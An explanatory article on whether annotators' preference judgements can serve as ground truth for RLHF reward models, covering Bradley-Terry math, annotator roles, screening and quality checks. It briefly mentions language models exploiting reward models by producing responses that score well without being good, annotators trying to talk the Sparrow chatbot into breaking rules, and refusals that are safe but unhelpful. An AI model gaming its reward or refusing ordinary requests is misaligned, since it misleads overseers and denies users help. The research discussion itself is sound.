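# Whether annotators' judgements can serve as ground truth for reward models

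## How annotators' comparisons become a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as the response's score. Annotators, who may be paid contractors or ordinary users, look at two responses to the same prompt and record which is better. Engineers then fit the reward model so that its scores predict those choices. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use the scores in training to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

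Developers treat a reward model's scores as a measure of how good a response is. In effect, they take the annotators' judgements as ground truth, the standard for deciding whether a label or a model is right. Whether the judgements can serve as that standard depends a good deal on the annotators, but also on how the training calculations use them.

After pretraining a language model on a large body of text, developers usually fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are answers that people wrote for it to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives the usual reasons for also training on comparisons. Good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity have no single correct example. People also find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

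### One comparison, step by step

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as president as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The resulting entry in the training data contains the prompt, the preferred response and the other response, but not the annotator's reason. The entry would be the same whether the annotator knew that Zuma had left office, liked the longer answer, or liked the caveat.

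Large projects collect such labels in bulk. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard. The team hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Some teams also ask how much better the preferred response is, but most discard this information before training. According to Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, an online textbook current to 2026, Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3, when the benefit had shrunk.

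The reward model itself usually begins as a copy of a language model. Engineers remove the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, and put in a layer that outputs one number. To connect two such numbers with one label they need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to get scores out of paired comparisons:

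P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Adding 10 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a score has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged 0.

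Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label, the quantity to minimise is the log-loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

If the reward model already scores GPT-4's answer 2 points above Flan's, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores Flan's answer 2 points higher, the loss is about 2.13, and the correction to the network is about seven times as strong. Over many thousands of labels, the scores settle at the values that best predict the annotators' choices.

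Developers then use the reward model to train the language model. The language model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, for InstructGPT) shifts the language model towards the responses that scored well. Because the reward model is only an approximation, a language model strongly optimised against it can find responses that score well without being good. Developers therefore normally subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, uses the same labels and the same Bradley-Terry assumption but trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model.

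### Where preference labels enter training in 2026

RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. The RLHF Book divides training after pretraining into fine-tuning on demonstrations, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code. Verifiable rewards have taken a growing share of the computing budget, and preferences cover much of what remains. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder.

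Preference labels often come from people who aren't employed by anyone training a model. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a study of how to weight training data, fits reward models to 155,577 preference labels from users of Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of anonymous models. It also uses labels that Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced for the same pairs. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, keeps an RLHF stage but collects no new labels. It takes only the prompts from an older public preference dataset and uses an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score every response. Any mistakes in that reward model pass into the new language model, whose output no annotator has seen.

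Practice at the largest companies is harder to establish. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI writes that its training data includes information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. That description would cover preference labels but doesn't name them. Lambert says a typical contract for human data costs around $500,000, and much of the first batches is wasted while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. He also notes that outsiders cannot check whether the resulting models reflect the instructions annotators received.

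### What the score measures

The log-loss has a property that is easy to derive and that settles what a reward gap is. Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair of responses and k of them choose A. Write d for the reward gap r(A) − r(B). Every vote for A adds −log σ(d) to the loss and every vote for B adds −log σ(−d), so the total is

L(d) = −k log σ(d) − (100 − k) log σ(−d)

The slope of this curve is 100σ(d) − k. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when σ(d) = k/100, that is, when the predicted probability equals the share of the vote. Solving for d gives

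d = ln(k / (100 − k))

The best-fitting reward gap is the log-odds of the vote share. With 70 of 100 votes for A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With 50 votes it is 0, and with 95 it is about 2.9. If all 100 votes go to A, no finite gap fits best, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and only the limits of training stop the gap from growing.

So a gap of 0.85 means that about 70% of this pool of annotators would pick A, not that A is better by 0.85 units of quality. If 95 annotators in 100 notice a clumsy sentence, it produces a large gap even if it hardly matters. A dangerous error that only 30 in 100 notice can produce a gap with the wrong sign, because the other 70 may prefer the response that contains it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, makes the dependence on annotators explicit by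 saying that its reward model predicts the log-odds that a summary is the better one "as judged by our labelers".

The gap also depends on how carefully the annotators work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who considers some pairs carefully and labels the others by a coin flip. If one label in five is a coin flip for the pair on which careful annotators split 70 to 30, the expected vote for A falls to 66 in 100, and the best-fitting gap falls from 0.85 to about 0.66, although the two responses are unchanged.

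In practice nobody gathers 100 votes on each pair. Ouyang and colleagues had most of their comparisons labelled by one contractor to save money, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, treat a single comparison per response as the normal case. They contrast this with Arena, which ranks whole chatbots and had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. A reward model therefore has to estimate the vote share on one pair from single votes on many similar pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as labels accumulate. These are the probabilities that annotators prefer one response to another, so the result gives some reason to trust the network's predictions of annotators' choices but doesn't address whether those choices are right.

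Inferring quality from votes takes further assumptions, and Sun and colleagues give a set sufficient to yield the Bradley-Terry formula. They assume that every response has a fixed true value, and that each annotator sees that value plus a personal bias and picks whichever response looks higher. They also assume that the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses is a random draw from a logistic distribution centred on zero. Under these assumptions, disagreement is noise around a common true value, and it averages out with enough labels.

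The weak point is the assumption that annotators' errors are centred on zero. Suppose every annotator overvalues confident prose by the same amount, c. Their choices, and therefore the fitted scores, will reflect a confident response's true value plus c. More labels from the same people will make the estimate of that sum more precise, but they can't separate the true value from c because each label reflects only the sum. The assumption of a fixed true value may also fail. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a true reward function might not exist for judgements of taste.

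The standard loss also doesn't depend on who the annotator is. It uses only the prompt, the preferred response and the other response, and the training code in the RLHF Book accordingly takes only their text. If a cardiologist's labels were attributed to an inattentive student and the student's to the cardiologist, the loss would be the same. A 70-to-30 split likewise gives the same reward gap whether all 100 annotators were wavering or 70 were certain of A and 30 were certain of B. Liu, Shi and Sun describe this as an implicit assumption that all annotators share one preference mechanism. Researchers have proposed losses with a term for each annotator, but a team has to add one deliberately.

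### Testing against more of the same labels

Engineers usually test a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons set aside before training in which the model gives the higher score to the response the annotator preferred. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues made the test somewhat harder by dividing their annotators into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on annotators whose labels were used in training, so the reward models had evidently learned more than individual annotators' quirks.

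These percentages are fairly close, and possibly very close, to the most that any model could achieve on this test, because the InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. When a pool of annotators splits 70 to 30 on a pair, even a model that always predicts the majority's choice matches a randomly chosen annotator only 70% of the time. Such a model would have reached about 84% on this test if the disagreement was spread evenly over all pairs, or about 73% if it was concentrated in pairs that split the annotators 50 to 50.

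Held-out accuracy, though, measures how well a reward model predicts annotators' choices. On some prompts, 80% of annotators might pick the worse response, perhaps because the better one contains an unwelcome truth. A reward model that always matches the majority would score 80% on held-out labels from these prompts while getting every pair wrong. A model that orders every pair correctly would score 20%. An engineer choosing between them by held-out accuracy would keep the first, and collecting ten times as many test labels would only make the engineer more confident in that choice. The five-group test has the same limit because all five groups came from one team working from one set of instructions. It can expose errors peculiar to some annotators, but not errors they all share.

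Detecting a shared error requires information from outside the pool, such as a benchmark with verifiable answers. Lambert separately criticizes reward-model accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy", because developers want a good language model, and a reward model that classifies pairs well does not always produce one.

### Five annotators who agree

Psychologists and survey researchers have long distinguished between the reliability and the validity of a measurement. Reliability is how consistently one annotator repeats a judgement, or several annotators agree on it. Validity is whether the judgement measures what people take it to measure.

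Suppose a prompt asks which planet in the solar system is the hottest. Response A says Mercury, because it is closest to the Sun. Response B correctly says Venus, because its thick atmosphere traps heat. Five annotators who only partly remember their school astronomy all choose A, and they choose it again a month later. Inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which annotators give the same label, is 100%. The labels are as reliable as they can be, but all five are invalid as measurements of factual accuracy. Because every vote favours A, minimising the log-loss pushes the reward gap as far in A's favour as training allows.

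Quality control would catch this mistake only if someone had already chosen a gold label for the item, which is a reference answer used to check annotators. If the gold label were B, all five annotators would fail the check. But a gold label is also somebody's judgement. If the person who chose it had made the same mistake about Mercury, the gold label would be A, all five would pass, and the project would record perfect agreement and perfect accuracy.

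High agreement still matters, because labels that are close to random cannot be valid measurements of anything. But raw percentages overstate agreement, since two annotators who guess at random between two responses agree half the time. Measures such as Cohen's kappa subtract this chance agreement. If chance agreement was one half, the 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT annotators gives a kappa of about 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

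This gap between agreement and quality has occurred in practice. Stiennon and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to train a summariser from human feedback produced summaries that its annotators rated highly but its researchers thought fairly poor. To address this, Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, and kept checking the annotators' choices against their own. This made the researchers' opinion the standard, and they said so openly, defining their task as producing summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments". Annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73% of the same kind of comparison.

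## What an annotator's judgement is supposed to stand for

Stiennon and colleagues could tell when an annotator had misjudged a summary, because they used their own opinion as the standard. Many developers are less explicit. If a developer never decides what the annotators' judgements should reproduce, nobody can say what counts as a wrong label.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles annotators might have. They might extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to review. They might supply evidence about a fact or about what some community thinks. Or they might hold authority, so that their decision settles how the system should behave. Coyne argues that each role calls for different annotators, instructions, checks and ways of combining votes, and that researchers often mix the roles in published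 projects without saying so.

### One question about harm

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Response A names bleach and ammonia, explains that they give off a toxic gas when mixed, and says to leave the room if that happens. Response B declines to discuss dangerous reactions and tells the user to read the packaging. An annotator has to say which response is more harmful.

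If the annotator's job is to extend the designers' judgement, the correct label is the one the designers would have given. Suppose a company has a policy of refusing every question about toxic gases. An annotator who marks B, the refusal, as more harmful has made a mistake, even if B would leave more people to poison themselves. The best annotator for this job has studied the policy and can predict how the designers would apply it. Designers can overrule a label they disagree with, because it was only a guess at their view.

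If annotators supply evidence about a fact, the correct label is whichever response would do more harm. That depends on how many people mix these products by accident, how many would do it on purpose, and how much difference either response would make. A doctor at a poison centre is well placed to judge this, and if she marks B, the designers have a reason to change their minds. Coyne adds that people exposed to a harm sometimes know about it when outsiders don't, so a pool of annotators with varied lives may notice harms that a uniform pool would miss.

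When annotators' judgements are meant to be evidence of a community's views, the correct answer is whatever people in that community think. A developer could ask someone who is good at predicting public opinion, such as an experienced forum moderator, or ask ordinary members of the community for their own opinions and treat them as a survey sample. A member of the sample who disagrees with everyone else has accurately reported a minority view rather than made an error.

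Authority is the least familiar of the three roles. A group of annotators decides, on the public's behalf, whether the system should give answers like A. According to Coyne, evidence gives designers a reason to believe something, and they may then conclude from it that they should act. An authoritative decision directly gives them a reason to act, because of who made it. No correct answer exists before the vote, but the decision must still reflect a reasonable view of what "harmful" means.

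Coyne says annotators have this kind of authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers have agreed to be bound by their judgements. He compares such a group to a small legislature. Although the designers hire the annotators and write the questions, Coyne argues that the annotators can still have power over them, since governments set up independent agencies and then accept their rulings. The comparison holds only if the designers actually give up the power to discard decisions they dislike.

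What makes an annotator unqualified therefore depends on the role. Failing to read the responses is about the only thing that disqualifies someone from all of them. The poison-centre doctor is unqualified for extension if she won't apply a policy she thinks is dangerous. She is an excellent judge of the facts, possibly a poor predictor of public opinion, and on a representative panel she has one vote like everyone else. An annotator who doesn't know that bleach and ammonia react is a bad source on the chemistry but a good member of a survey sample or a panel. Removing him for ignorance would make the sample less accurate and weaken the panel's claim to be representative.

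### Instructions, checks and votes

The table below applies this scheme to the cleaning products. Coyne associates gold labels with extension because he has in mind labels that designers write. The entries for experts and surveys apply his reasoning to gold labels from other sources.

| Role | A suitable question | Are gold labels a fair check? | Is agreement a fair check? | Combining votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
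| Extension | Which response does our policy count as more harmful? | Yes, if the designers write them | Yes | Majority |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, which response would lead to more injuries? | Yes, if experts or injury data supply them | Partly, since annotators can share an error | Majority, if annotators are usually right |
| Evidence about a community's views | Which response would most people here find more harmful? | Only for predictions, against a survey | No, since disagreement is part of the answer | Keep the percentages |
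| Authority | Should the system be allowed to give this answer? | No | No | Whatever rule is fair, perhaps majority |

How an instruction is worded matters because simply asking whether a response is offensive is compatible with every role an annotator could have. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes two contrasting prompts, though they were written for an AI judge and not for people. One asks the judge to use its overall judgement to decide whether a response is harmful. The other gives two answers to a question on Reddit and asks which one readers are more likely to upvote. Reddit's vote count settles the second question, but nothing comparable can settle the first until someone decides whose idea of harm the judge should apply.

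The meaning of a reward gap also depends on which role the annotators have. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators say that A is more harmful. The best-fitting reward gap is then about 0.41 in favour of B. If the annotators are a representative sample and the question is what the community thinks, the developer wanted to know that 60%. If the question is about the designers' policy or about injuries, only the direction of the majority bears on the answer, and the size of the gap mostly reflects how hard the annotators found the question. The gap fits least well when the annotators are treated as an authority. A rule that a legislature passes by 60 votes to 40 is binding, but a gap of 0.41 is a mild preference that training can easily give up for a gain in some other quality.

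When annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgement, there is some evidence that treating disagreement as noise works. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common label from three annotators instead of one annotator's label, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. But the researchers also disagreed with each other. They agreed on roughly 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed together, so they partly had to create a shared judgement by talking to each other.

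### How published projects fit

Coyne places the two OpenAI projects, on summaries and on InstructGPT, under extension. Ouyang and colleagues support this reading explicitly, writing that they are "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers", because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. They also screened candidate annotators partly for agreement with the researchers' own labels.

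Whether an annotator's judgement is right can depend on the instructions. While collecting training labels, the InstructGPT team told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An annotator could therefore have preferred a response in the first phase, rejected the same response in the second, and been right both times, because the researchers' priorities had changed.

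The team did at one stage ask something closer to a factual question, whether a response was "potentially harmful". It dropped the question because annotators had to speculate too much about how people would use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether a response denigrated a protected group or contained violent content. Annotators can answer those by reading the response, but a response with none of these problems can still harm someone.

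Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) took a different approach in an early Anthropic project, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. They chose annotators mainly for the quality and variety of their conversations with the AI, and did not filter annotators by agreement. Coyne reads this as an example of the evidence role.

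The labels had a known weakness as evidence about facts. Bai and colleagues did not expect annotators to do much fact-checking, and report that annotators often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. The labels were also a narrow source of evidence about a community's views, since about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data when the team first reviewed its annotators. Annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. That would be a poor result for extension, where annotators are meant to extend the researchers' own judgement, but it would not be a fault in a survey of opinion.

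The instructions also left less to annotators' judgement than the stated aim suggests. The team told annotators that lying isn't helpful and gave them sample responses with verdicts. In one example, about introducing a new dog to a cat, the team marked down one response for inventing statistics and another for claiming to own pets. On honesty, at least, Anthropic was asking annotators to apply its own standard to new responses.

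In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow and asked annotators much narrower questions. The researchers wrote 23 rules, including bans on threatening statements and financial advice. In one task, they gave each annotator a single rule and asked them to talk Sparrow into breaking it, then to say whether it had. In a separate task, annotators chose the response they thought best.

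Coyne counts Sparrow as evidence too, because an annotator can seemingly detect whether a response offers financial advice. But this seems to describe only the annotators' part. The researchers decided what counted as harmful by setting the rules, drawing on published classifications of harmful language and, for legal, financial and medical advice, on an in-house legal expert. Annotators then supplied evidence about whether a rule had been broken. Coyne finds a similar division in constitutional AI, in which a language model applies principles that designers have written. Sparrow seems to use the same arrangement, except that people apply the rules.

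Coyne's main example of authority is jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022. Their method models each annotator in a dataset individually. The person deploying the system then chooses which people or groups should decide its output, and in what proportions. For a system that judges toxic comments, for example, that person could give more jury seats to members of the groups that the comments attack. Coyne cites Gordon and colleagues' argument that no classifier can please everyone, so somebody has to choose whose labels count.

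Jury learning makes that choice visible, but it probably doesn't give annotators authority in Coyne's sense. The operator picks the jury, can pick another if the verdict is unwelcome, and receives predicted votes instead of real ones. A representative jury would come much closer to having that authority if the operator had promised to accept its verdict.

### Mixing the roles

Some of these roles are compatible. People accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because jurors are chosen at random, so a judgement can serve as both evidence and authority. A judgement can also be both extension and evidence. If the designers themselves want annotators to find out what really causes injuries, they should hire people who know about injuries. But extension and authority are incompatible, because a developer can't treat annotators as independent representatives of the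 public while removing those who disagree with the developer.

Coyne describes three ways projects go wrong. In self-defeat, parts of the process work against each other, as when a developer wants to learn a community's standards but screens out everyone who departs from the developer's own. In fragmentation, vague instructions leave annotators to pick different roles, and the dataset becomes a mixture of answers to different questions. In misattribution, a developer's public account of the process doesn't match what it did. A company might announce that ordinary people judged its chatbot safe after coaching and filtering them until they agreed with it. Coyne considers this the most serious failure, because the annotators then appear responsible for any harm when most of the responsibility is still the company's.

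Coyne's examples of self-defeat are weaker than the idea itself. One is that Ouyang and colleagues tested candidate annotators for InstructGPT on flagging sensitive text, which he takes to suggest the evidence role. But they had labelled that text themselves and measured how closely candidates agreed with them, which is what extension requires. They also asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. Here the designers plausibly wanted annotators to know something they didn't know themselves, and Coyne's account allows for that. His other example is Anthropic's chat channel for discussing hard cases, which did reduce the annotators' independence, though he grants that it may have been necessary in practice.

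Fragmentation is a more convincing charge. Coyne quotes InstructGPT's general instruction to make sure that responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" and says that annotators wouldn't know whose standard to apply. The surrounding text defines each term and gives rules for trading them off, but it also has annotators apply different standards. It tells them to ask which response is more likely to hurt an end user, which is a question of fact, but for borderline cases it tells them to ask which response they would rather receive themselves. All 19 annotators who answered a survey agreed that the instructions were clear. This suggests they were confident in their readings, but those readings may still have differed.

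### Splitting the question

Coyne recommends breaking annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for annotators in each. He would leave tone largely to the designers, since the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. He would seek evidence about the facts for a medication dose, and evidence about a community's views for whether song lyrics are offensive. He would look to authority on whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy, such as who won the 2020 US presidential election. That question has a true answer, which the public can't change, but Coyne thinks the public has a claim to decide whether the chatbot should give it.

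Work by Bai and colleagues offers some support for asking annotators separate questions about separate qualities. They collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels separately, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense if refusing is often the least harmful response and also the least helpful. An annotator who is asked only which response is "better" has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and the label doesn't record how they did it. Separate questions don't necessarily require separate reward models, though, since the larger models trained on both sets of labels learned to do well on both.

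Glaese and colleagues on the Sparrow team tested how narrower questions affect agreement by having annotators judge 1,078 conversations against each specific harm rule and against one general rule forbidding harmful statements. Agreement on whether any specific rule had been broken was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Agreement on the general rule was 0.37. In a related test, a classifier that learned the rules separately detected violations better than one that learned a single "unsafe" category.

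This is decent evidence that specific questions produce more reliable labels, but it can't show that the labels are more valid. Annotators may easily agree on whether a response gives financial advice, but their agreement doesn't establish whether the advice would hurt anyone. The specific rules also missed some harms. When annotators were looking for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered, all involving dangerous information or misinformation. It seems sensible to keep a general question alongside the specific ones, if only to find out which rules are missing.

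Splitting also leaves open how to combine the dimensions. Reinforcement learning usually needs one number, so someone has to decide how to weigh harmlessness against helpfulness. Coyne acknowledges this and replies that a single overall question hides the same weighting. He suggests asking whether the weights themselves call for extension, evidence or authority. That is fair, but his scheme only helps organise the hardest decision, which someone still has to make.

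### Can an annotator be wrong about "which do you prefer?"

Asking annotators only which response they prefer might avoid these problems. Unless she misclicks, an attentive annotator who says she prefers A can hardly be mistaken, at least about her preference at that moment, so her label is ground truth for her own preference.

Developers usually want to know something other than what an annotator prefers. The InstructGPT annotators judged replies to other people's prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that what a user intended may differ from what an annotator took the prompt to mean, so an annotator's preference is at best evidence of the user's. Anthropic's annotators wrote their own requests, which avoids this problem, but they still liked responses with broken links, presumably because they hadn't clicked on the links.

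Coyne suggests that developers can treat an annotator's answer to "which do you prefer?" as an exercise of authority rather than as evidence. By his own conditions, however, asking the question isn't enough to give annotators that authority. A contractor whom the developer hired, trained and can dismiss represents nobody in particular. Even a properly chosen panel with a binding vote could only decide what the chatbot should do. It could legitimately forbid chatbots to discuss cleaning products, but its vote wouldn't change the fact that mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous.

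Preference and quality are sometimes nearly the same thing. If two explanations are equally accurate and a reader finds one of them warmer, that one may be better for her simply because she likes it more. Metz and colleagues doubt that a true reward function exists for such judgements of taste. Her label is then ground truth about which explanation is better for her, but only evidence about which is better for other people. Once the reward model uses it to score responses for them, it matters again whether she is typical.

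Most preferences, though, rest partly on beliefs about the world, which can be false. Bai and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other response is fluent and detailed, but it gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win; the total is 538. Anthropic's reward models scored the second response much higher. The researchers wrote both responses by hand, and suspect that the models did badly partly because they had been trained only on machine-written text. Many people would probably make the same choice and report it sincerely. If they later learned that the figure was wrong, many would change their minds, but the label would already be in the training data.

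## How annotators are selected, trained and checked

Companies that collect preference labels try to keep bad labels out of the training data, mainly by controlling who provides them. They recruit, test and instruct annotators, check their work and remove some of them. Each test or check compares an annotator's answers with someone else's or with the annotator's own earlier answers, so what a pass means depends on where the reference answers came from.

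### Recruitment and screening

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues recruited InstructGPT's annotators through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Bai and colleagues also used Upwork, but about 80% of their data came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks. There they invited only workers in the United States who held the site's "master" qualification. They had tried a wider, international pool and thought its data was considerably worse, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

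*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, lists two standard criteria for screening annotators: agreement with each other and agreement with experts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues acted as the experts. They compared candidates' flags on sensitive text and rankings of responses with their own, and marked candidates' written responses to delicate prompts from 1 to 7. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement on both the flags and the rankings, and an average mark of 6 for the writing. The researchers couldn't legally hire by demographic criteria, so they also considered for which groups candidates felt able to recognise sensitive speech, which made the final choice subjective.

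A threshold of 75% is slightly above the 73% rate at which the researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarisation project agreed with one another. A short test will misjudge many candidates near the threshold. On a test of 50 comparisons, a candidate who would agree with the researchers 72% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of reaching 75%, while one who would agree 80% of the time has nearly a one-in-five chance of falling short.

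Bai and colleagues instead chose annotators by their conversations with the AI. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge its answers well, and they found writing easier to check than labels. They measured agreement only afterwards, on about 320 comparisons, where annotators and researchers agreed 63% of the time, as mentioned earlier. They called this poor by the standard of OpenAI's projects, but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, although it had learned from the annotators' labels. It had probably averaged out some of the annotators' lapses.

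This 63% can't be compared with InstructGPT's 72.6% to judge the effect of screening, because it measures agreement between annotators and researchers, while InstructGPT's figure measures agreement among annotators. A better comparison is with a second group that Ouyang and colleagues hired for InstructGPT from the same suppliers, without any screening. These annotators agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show that screening lowered agreement, but it gives no sign that screening raised it. That isn't very surprising, since the screening test selected people who agreed with the researchers, and unscreened annotators may agree with one another about things the researchers would reject.

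### Instructions and calibration

Annotators who pass a screen still need to learn what the developer wants. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first projects of this kind, the researchers sent Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves. Examples like these show annotators how the researchers would choose, and a supplier can also use them to check the annotators' work.

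Instructions often change once work begins. Ouyang and colleagues rewrote theirs when annotators found them confusing and as the researchers "developed a better understanding" of what they wanted to measure. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, advice from a company that supplies annotators, recommends updating the scoring guide while reviewing the first submissions. This is sensible, but a dataset collected over several months may then contain answers to slightly different questions. Mercor also suggests having annotators review each other's work, which means checking it against another annotator's reading of the guide.

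The best figures on how much clearer instructions can help come from *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), which introduced a test for reward models that judge answers about images. The project recruited specialists in mathematics and in each of 30 academic subjects, as well as annotators for general questions, and offered an unusually high $250 an hour. Three annotators judged each item. In early pilots, all three agreed on whether a response was correct only 61% of the time.

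Some annotators had been marking responses down for debatable details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers told annotators to look only for major errors, including major omissions, and explained what counted as a major error of vision, reasoning or knowledge. Unanimity on correctness rose to 75%, and agreement on which response was better rose from 63% to 75%.

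Unanimity among three people is a stricter measure than agreement between two. When three annotators answer yes or no, at least two always agree, so even a split verdict contains one agreeing pair out of three. The rise in unanimity from 61% to 75% corresponds to a rise in agreement between pairs of annotators from 74% to about 83%. The improvement is substantial, but the figures come from successive pilots, not a randomised comparison, so practice or changes in the material may have contributed. The new instructions also narrowed the question by telling annotators to ignore small mistakes, even ones they had correctly noticed, and that alone could raise agreement.

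Asking annotators separate questions can also increase agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on which response was more helpful and 66.5% on which was safer, against 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Their agreement with the researchers rose too.

### How many checks expose a careless annotator?

After training, a company can have an expert relabel some of an annotator's comparisons and count how often the two agree. This works well when the right answer is obvious and badly when it isn't. Liu, Wang and colleagues, whose model has annotators consider some pairs carefully and flip a coin on the rest, give a formula for the rate of agreement:

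P(agreement) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

Here η is the share of pairs that the annotator considers carefully, p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers A, and q is the chance that the expert does. Suppose p and q are both 0.7. A fully careful annotator (η = 1) agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and an annotator who flips a coin on one pair in five (η = 0.8) agrees 56.4% of the time. The company would need roughly 10,000 checks to tell these two annotators apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction. If p and q are both 0.98, the agreement rates are about 96% and 87%, and roughly 90 checks are enough.

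Real datasets mix clear and unclear pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the minimum number of checks needed on four public preference datasets, even if the checker knew the true split of opinion on every pair. On three of the datasets, achieving a reasonably low error rate took 100 to 500 checks per annotator. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert might have to relabel several hundred of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company that can afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, but would then need someone to assess the experts.

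One proposed check is to show annotators some pairs twice. Each annotator's second choice is compared with their own first choice, so disagreement between annotators doesn't affect the result. If careful annotators repeat their choice 95% of the time, someone who flips a coin on one pair in five will repeat it 86% of the time, and about 110 repeated pairs are enough to tell the two apart. The method depends on careful annotators being that consistent. It also misses anyone who is consistent for a bad reason, such as always choosing the longer response.

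### Gold questions and bonuses

Companies mix gold questions, which are comparisons with a gold label, into annotators' ordinary work. Suppose careful annotators get 95% of them right and the company requires 16 correct answers out of 20. Someone who guesses every time passes less than 1% of the time, but someone who guesses on one question in five still passes about six times in seven. Raising the pass mark to 18 would fail more than half of these occasional guessers, but also about 8% of careful annotators. A small set of gold questions can therefore identify people who always guess, but it can't reliably distinguish careful annotators from those who sometimes guess because they're tired.

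Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study what happens when annotators' pay depends on their answers to gold questions. They use a principal-agent model, economists' standard description of an employer who can't see how hard an employee works. The company first announces a base wage, a bonus and the test for earning the bonus. The annotator then decides how hard to work, weighing the likely pay against the effort. The company sees only the answers to n gold questions, from which it estimates the annotator's effort, and it pays the bonus if the estimate passes the test.

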